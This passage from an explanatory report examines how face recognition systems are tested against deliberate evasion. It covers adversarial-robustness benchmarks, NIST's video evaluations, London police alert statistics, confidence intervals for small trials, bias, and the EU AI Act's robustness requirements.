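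Using the match score to select faces has a different weakness. If an operator purified only faces that scored just below the threshold, the rule would select attacks that barely prevented a match but miss stronger ones. In edited photographs, for example, the printed mask of Zolfi and colleagues lowered the average similarity far below the threshold.

Running a defence only on faces that trigger an alert would help against impersonation but not evasion, as with attack detection. Even a purifier that took 17 seconds per face would process ten alerts in under three minutes, but it would delay each alert by 17 seconds.

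## What benchmarks, official tests and police figures measure

Benchmarks for adversarial robustness mostly use altered photographs, while official tests of surveillance video use footage of people who are not trying to avoid recognition. Police forces publish how many faces their cameras scan and how many alerts are false, but these figures do not include wanted people whom the system misses. None of these sources can show how often people deliberately evade a live system.

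### Attacked photographs and unattacked video

*RobFR*, the 2020 benchmark by Yang, Yang and colleagues, calculates new attacks for the models it tests, which takes a lot of computation. It covers 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences and two commercial services.

Yaoyao Zhong and Weihong Deng avoided this problem in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020). They altered photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild to fool unfamiliar models as well, and published them as a fixed collection called TALFW. The photographs fooled four commercial services that the researchers had not queried when making the changes. Anyone can test a system on TALFW as easily as on the original photographs, but developers can also train on it and get a misleadingly good score.

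*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) extends the idea to eight kinds of change, including glasses, face masks, lighting and head position. Its suite, ROBFACE, can also produce new test sets if a developer has trained on the old one.

*Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* and IJB-S contain the blur, distance and awkward angles of real surveillance footage, but no adversarial attacks. SuHiFiMask contains attacks filmed by surveillance cameras, but researchers use it to test whether software detects a disguise, not whether a watchlist system recognises the person wearing it.

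| Benchmark | Material | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobFR | Photographs attacked digitally | How well a model withstands attacks, many of them designed for that model | Worn patterns on camera, tracks and alerts |
| TALFW | Fixed set of digitally altered photographs | Accuracy under attacks that transfer | Attacks designed for the system being tested, and video |
| ROBFACE | Renewable set of digitally altered photographs | Accuracy under eight kinds of change | Attacks designed for the system being tested, and video |
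| *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* | Low-resolution surveillance faces | Identification of people who may not be enrolled | Attacks |
| IJB-S | Surveillance video and enrolled images | Matching people across poor footage | Attacks |
| SuHiFiMask | Surveillance footage of masks, prints and screens | Detection of disguises | Whether the system still recognises the wearer |
| NIST's Face in Video Evaluation | Video of known people in several scenes | Enrolled people missed, and false matches | Deliberate evasion |

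### How ROBFACE works

To build the test for glasses, Zhang and Sun started with 6,000 pairs of face photographs. Software drew glasses on one face in each pair and adjusted them step by step, using one recognition model as a guide. This produced about 600,000 altered pairs. A second program then selected 2,334 of them, aiming for results close to those of full white-box attacks on five recognition models. The complete suite has 26,336 pairs.

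A system's score for one kind of change is the share of altered pairs that it judges correctly:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x',y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=y]$$

Here $T$ is the test set, $x'$ is an altered pair, $y$ is the right answer (same person or different people), and $h(x')$ is the system's answer. The tester needs only the system's answers, so the suite also works on a commercial product whose internals are secret.

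On nine recognition models, the scores correlated with the results of full attacks at 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the kind of change. The suite took an average of 14 to 167 seconds per model for each kind of change, while full attacks took from 19 minutes to nearly four hours.

A high correlation means the suite ranks systems well, but its scores can still be too high. If three systems scored 80%, 60% and 40% on the suite and 50%, 40% and 30% under full attacks, the correlation would be perfect even though all three suite scores were too high. Zhang and Sun found a gap of this kind for changes in lighting.

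The results also depend heavily on how the test images are selected. Without the terms that prevent overfitting, the glasses test matched the full attacks perfectly on the five models used to select the images. On unfamiliar models the correlation was −0.83, so the test ranked them almost in reverse order. Only three models were unfamiliar, so they are limited evidence of how well even the version with those terms will work on new designs.

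### Developers who train on the test

Zhang and Sun use "adaptive attack" to mean a developer training a system on the published test to inflate its score. When they tried this with one model, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, but fell to 0.52 on a new test set selected with a different random seed.

The paper argues that the remaining improvement is real, because training on the suite is a form of adversarial training. That is plausible, but the same method produced the altered photographs in both the suite and the new set, so the model might also have benefited from familiarity with it. A fresh white-box attack on the retrained model would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

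ROBFACE's patterns are not designed to get past a defence, so the suite is not an adaptive test of one, even with a different seed. It is therefore better suited to checking whether a software update has weakened an existing system than to testing a new defence.

### NIST's tests of people on the move

NIST's Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE) is closer to surveillance. It tested 36 algorithms from 16 suppliers on footage from places such as a boarding gate, an aircraft loading bridge, a luggage area, a sports arena and a transport terminus. According to the 2017 report by Grother and colleagues, most of the people filmed were unaware of the cameras, and they were generally neither cooperative nor actively uncooperative.

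The footage includes people whose enrolled pictures NIST has, so NIST can count how many of them the software misses. For the 2024 round, 11 developers submitted 31 algorithms. The table shows the share of enrolled people missed by the best algorithm in each round, as Hom and colleagues reported in April 2025.

| Scene | People enrolled | False positives allowed | Missed in 2015 | Missed in 2024 |
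|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large in every scene, though the zeros are rounded. Video journalism is still difficult because the celebrities often turn far to one side and their enrolled pictures vary too. The starting figure for the boarding gate is uncertain because the 2017 report gives a miss rate of 18% for the same number of enrolled people, twice the 9% in the table, and the slides do not explain the difference.

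The 2017 report also tested ways to reduce misses when people are not trying to hide. On the loading bridge, a screen that attracted attention with sound and video reduced the best algorithm's miss rate from 26% to 10%. Combining three cameras without the screen reduced it to 16%. In the sports arena, the best algorithm missed 14% of people at one well-placed camera, but 2% when it used all their appearances at that camera over several hours. With every camera and appearance combined, it missed 1%.

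These results suggest that an evader would have to succeed repeatedly, because one clear appearance can be enough to identify them. However, Grother and colleagues point out that combining appearances over hours is useful mainly after the event. For example, it doesn't help a shop to learn at closing time that a known thief came in that morning.

The 2024 round added footage from long distances, high cameras and drones. The software could recognise people at 300 metres through strong air turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres. The people in that test cooperated and the cameras had long lenses, so the result does not show that an ordinary street camera can recognise someone at 300 metres.

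Hom and colleagues give time limits for the algorithms but no measured speeds. Algorithms were allowed up to 1.5 seconds per frame per person to process video on one processor core, and one second to search 10,000 enrolled people. The first limit is 150 times the 10 milliseconds available per face in the earlier two-camera example, so an algorithm could meet NIST's limits and still be too slow for live surveillance on similar hardware.

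### A missing report and an excluded question

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) scheduled the public report for late 2024 or early 2025. The April 2025 slides moved it to the second or third quarter of 2025. On 17 May 2026, NIST's page for the 2024 round listed no published report, but its latest status entry was from August 2024, so the page may have been out of date.

Neither round tests deliberate evasion, and the slides explicitly list its detection as out of scope.

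NIST's scoring method would suit the kind of evasion test described earlier, because it counts a person as missed only if none of their tracks reaches the threshold.

NIST's 2023 presentation attack test covers part of this gap, but not whether the system still recognises the person in the disguise.

The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers whole systems as well as attack detectors. For detectors, it defines the share of attacks that pass as genuine and the share of genuine presentations flagged as attacks. For identification systems, it also defines the share of attempts in which the system fails to return the identity of a "concealer", someone who wants to avoid being matched to their own record.

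That measure could apply to someone in an adversarial mask. But the standard does not prescribe particular patterns or set a pass mark, and it covers only attacks at the camera, not later changes to the video stream.

### What police figures count

The Metropolitan Police publish some of the most detailed figures on live face recognition. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the force's system scanned more than 3 million faces in the 12 months to September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts. The table adds results from two smaller trials.

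| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police trial, figures from September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | None directly from face recognition |

The annual arrest figure comes from Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, which also reports that the force has not published a 2026 edition of its annual report. The Croydon figures are from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the rail figures are from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

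The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives a second, slightly higher figure for London of 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces "last year", which probably means the calendar year 2025. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, after the 10 false alerts officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

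Reuters reports that the watchlist held about 17,000 people. If the system compared every face with a list of that size, it made about 51 billion comparisons and produced only ten false alerts, or one for every 5 billion. Such a low rate suggests a strict threshold, which also makes evasion easier.

### Why a missed person leaves no record

If $W$ people on the watchlist walk past the cameras and the system correctly alerts officers to $A$ of them, then

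$$\text{share missed}=1-\frac{A}{W}$$

The police know the number of correct alerts, $A$, but not the number of people on the watchlist who walked past, $W$. For example, 900 correct alerts could mean that 1,000 people on the watchlist walked past and the system missed 10% of them, or that 9,000 walked past and it missed 90%. The number of false alerts would not distinguish these cases, because false alerts are triggered by people who are not on the list.

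Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the first 330,000 faces in the rail trial produced no correct alerts, and the campaign group calls the trial a failure. The count alone does not show whether nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed everyone who did. A comparison with Croydon, where police made 173 arrests from a similar number of faces, does not show this either, because the places and watchlists may have been very different.

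People on the watchlist can also avoid the cameras. The Metropolitan Police put up signs at deployments, so someone who reads one in time can turn back or look down. But covering part of the head does not always work. At a deployment in Victoria that Reuters attended, officers arrested a man in a hoodie and baseball cap after an alert.

Grother and colleagues describe ordinary disguises (hats, glasses and masks) as ubiquitous in bank robberies since the arrival of security cameras. The police figures described here contain no confirmed case of someone using an adversarial pattern to evade a live watchlist system, though people may have tried.

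Data on searches of recordings have a similar gap. UK police request more than 300,000 of these searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Inspectors found that forces often had too little information to judge how well they used the searches or how much the searches contributed to investigations. This makes it hard to estimate how many people who evade a live camera could be found later.

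### Tests with a known answer

Testers can count the people a system misses only if they know who on the watchlist has walked past the camera. The UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), measures two rates when it tests police systems. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system matches to someone on it.

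The National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated facial recognition for the Metropolitan and South Wales police. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that the forces already knew from NIST's tests that the algorithm performed well, and wanted to know how it worked in operational conditions. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), the NPL treated the system as a black box and measured its results.

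In *Security Matters* magazine, Sims quotes the Metropolitan Police as giving a true positive rate of 89% at a threshold of 0.6 "or above". Raising the threshold cannot increase this rate, so it could be lower at 0.64, which the Metropolitan Police say they typically use. At 89%, a system that correctly identified 1,000 people would have missed about 124 others. The police figures do not count these ordinary misses either.

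In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported the same two rates for another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* covers a test at several thresholds with watchlists of up to 180,000 people, more than ten times the size of the list Reuters describes.

A test like this could also measure evasion if some enrolled volunteers wore adversarial patterns.

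### What a trial with 30 people can show

In the corridor trial by Zolfi and colleagues, the system identified one of 30 people in the adversarial fabric mask, or about 3%. The true rate for people like these could be much higher or lower. An exact 95% interval for $x$ identifications among $n$ people runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^i(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^i(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

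With $x=1$ and $n=30$, the interval is about 0.1% to 17%. If the system's true identification rate for wearers were 17%, a trial of 30 people would produce one identification or none about 2.5% of the time.

The table gives the same calculation for evasion in several trials described earlier.

| Trial | People who evaded recognition | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared lamps, Zhou and colleagues | 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% |
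| Projector against a commercial system, Nguyen and colleagues | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Adversarial fabric mask, Zolfi and colleagues | 29 of 30 | 83–99.9% |
| Most effective comparison mask, Zolfi and colleagues | At most 5 of 30 | At most 35% |

The trial was small, but the intervals for the adversarial and comparison masks are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the adversarial mask's advantage in that corridor.

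Repeating the test on the same people adds less information than the number of attempts suggests. For example, the 125 attempts in the test by Leonenkova and colleagues came from only five people, with 25 attempts each. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 125 attempts would be worth about 22 independent ones. For a success rate of 48%, the approximate 95% interval would widen from 39–57% to 27–69%.

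Police counts of false alerts are also too small to give precise rates. One false alert among 470,000 faces in Croydon is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 84,000, if false alerts are independent. The difference between 10 and 12 false alerts in two overlapping years could easily be due to chance.

### Who and what the trials leave out

These intervals account only for chance. They do not cover people, places or software unlike those in the trial.

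Face recognition should be tested separately by skin tone because some systems make mistakes much more often for some groups than for others. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that, in an NPL test, the software that searches the UK's Police National Database produced false positives for 5.5% of black people, 4.0% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people. Trained operators in all UK police forces use this software, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

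The results concern searches of stored images, so they do not show that live systems have the same bias. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved black people. The force called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. The exact 95% confidence interval for eight out of 10 is 44 to 97%. Judging whether black people were overrepresented also requires knowing what share of the people scanned were black.

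An adversarial pattern might also work better on some groups than others, but this would be hard to detect in a trial of 30 people. If the trial included six groups of five and the system identified nobody in one group, the true identification rate for that group could still be as high as 52%.

Age is another gap in these evaluations. The participants in Guetta and colleagues' make-up trial were aged 20 to 28. Older people may have deeper lines or a watchlist picture taken many years earlier, and either could change how much an attack lowers the score. ROBFACE simulates changes in age but applies them separately from the adversarial patterns.

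The corridor trials used one or two cameras indoors. In NIST's 2017 report, raising the camera in a sports arena from 1.83 to 2.44 metres increased the miss rate from 13% to 15% for one algorithm and from 43% to 63% for another. An attack tested at head height might therefore look much more successful under a street camera mounted higher up, even if the pattern had no greater effect.

The choice of software can matter even more. With professional ceiling cameras, algorithms from experienced developers missed between 20% and more than 90% of people. The trials described earlier did not test the commercial NEC system that the Metropolitan Police use.

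### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake ("adversarial examples or model evasion").

The Act lists face recognition that identifies people at a distance as a high-risk use. That entry excludes software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as at a passport gate. The Act also bans most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes.

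The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). For biometric systems on the high-risk list, the new date is 2 December 2027.

Article 15 does not specify which attacks to test, how much the attacker should know or how many evaders a system may miss. The Act leaves these details to European standards, and delays in writing the standards were one reason for the postponement.

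Existing international standards cover parts of such a test. The NPL's 2023 evaluation followed ISO/IEC 19795, which sets out how to measure and report biometric accuracy. Grother and colleagues contributed FIVE's methods to ISO/IEC 30137-2, a standard for testing surveillance systems, which was still a working draft in early 2017. Together with the concealer rate in ISO/IEC 30107-3, these standards provide ways to count recognised people, false alerts and successful disguises. None of the three prescribes an adaptive attack on a complete video system, so testers would have to design one themselves.

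The EU Act does not govern police in London, but the UK government plans its own law, with an independent body that could pause deployments. According to Biometric Update, police would have to show evidence from independent tests that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. That requirement concerns bias, so it would not by itself oblige anyone to test how easily people can evade recognition.
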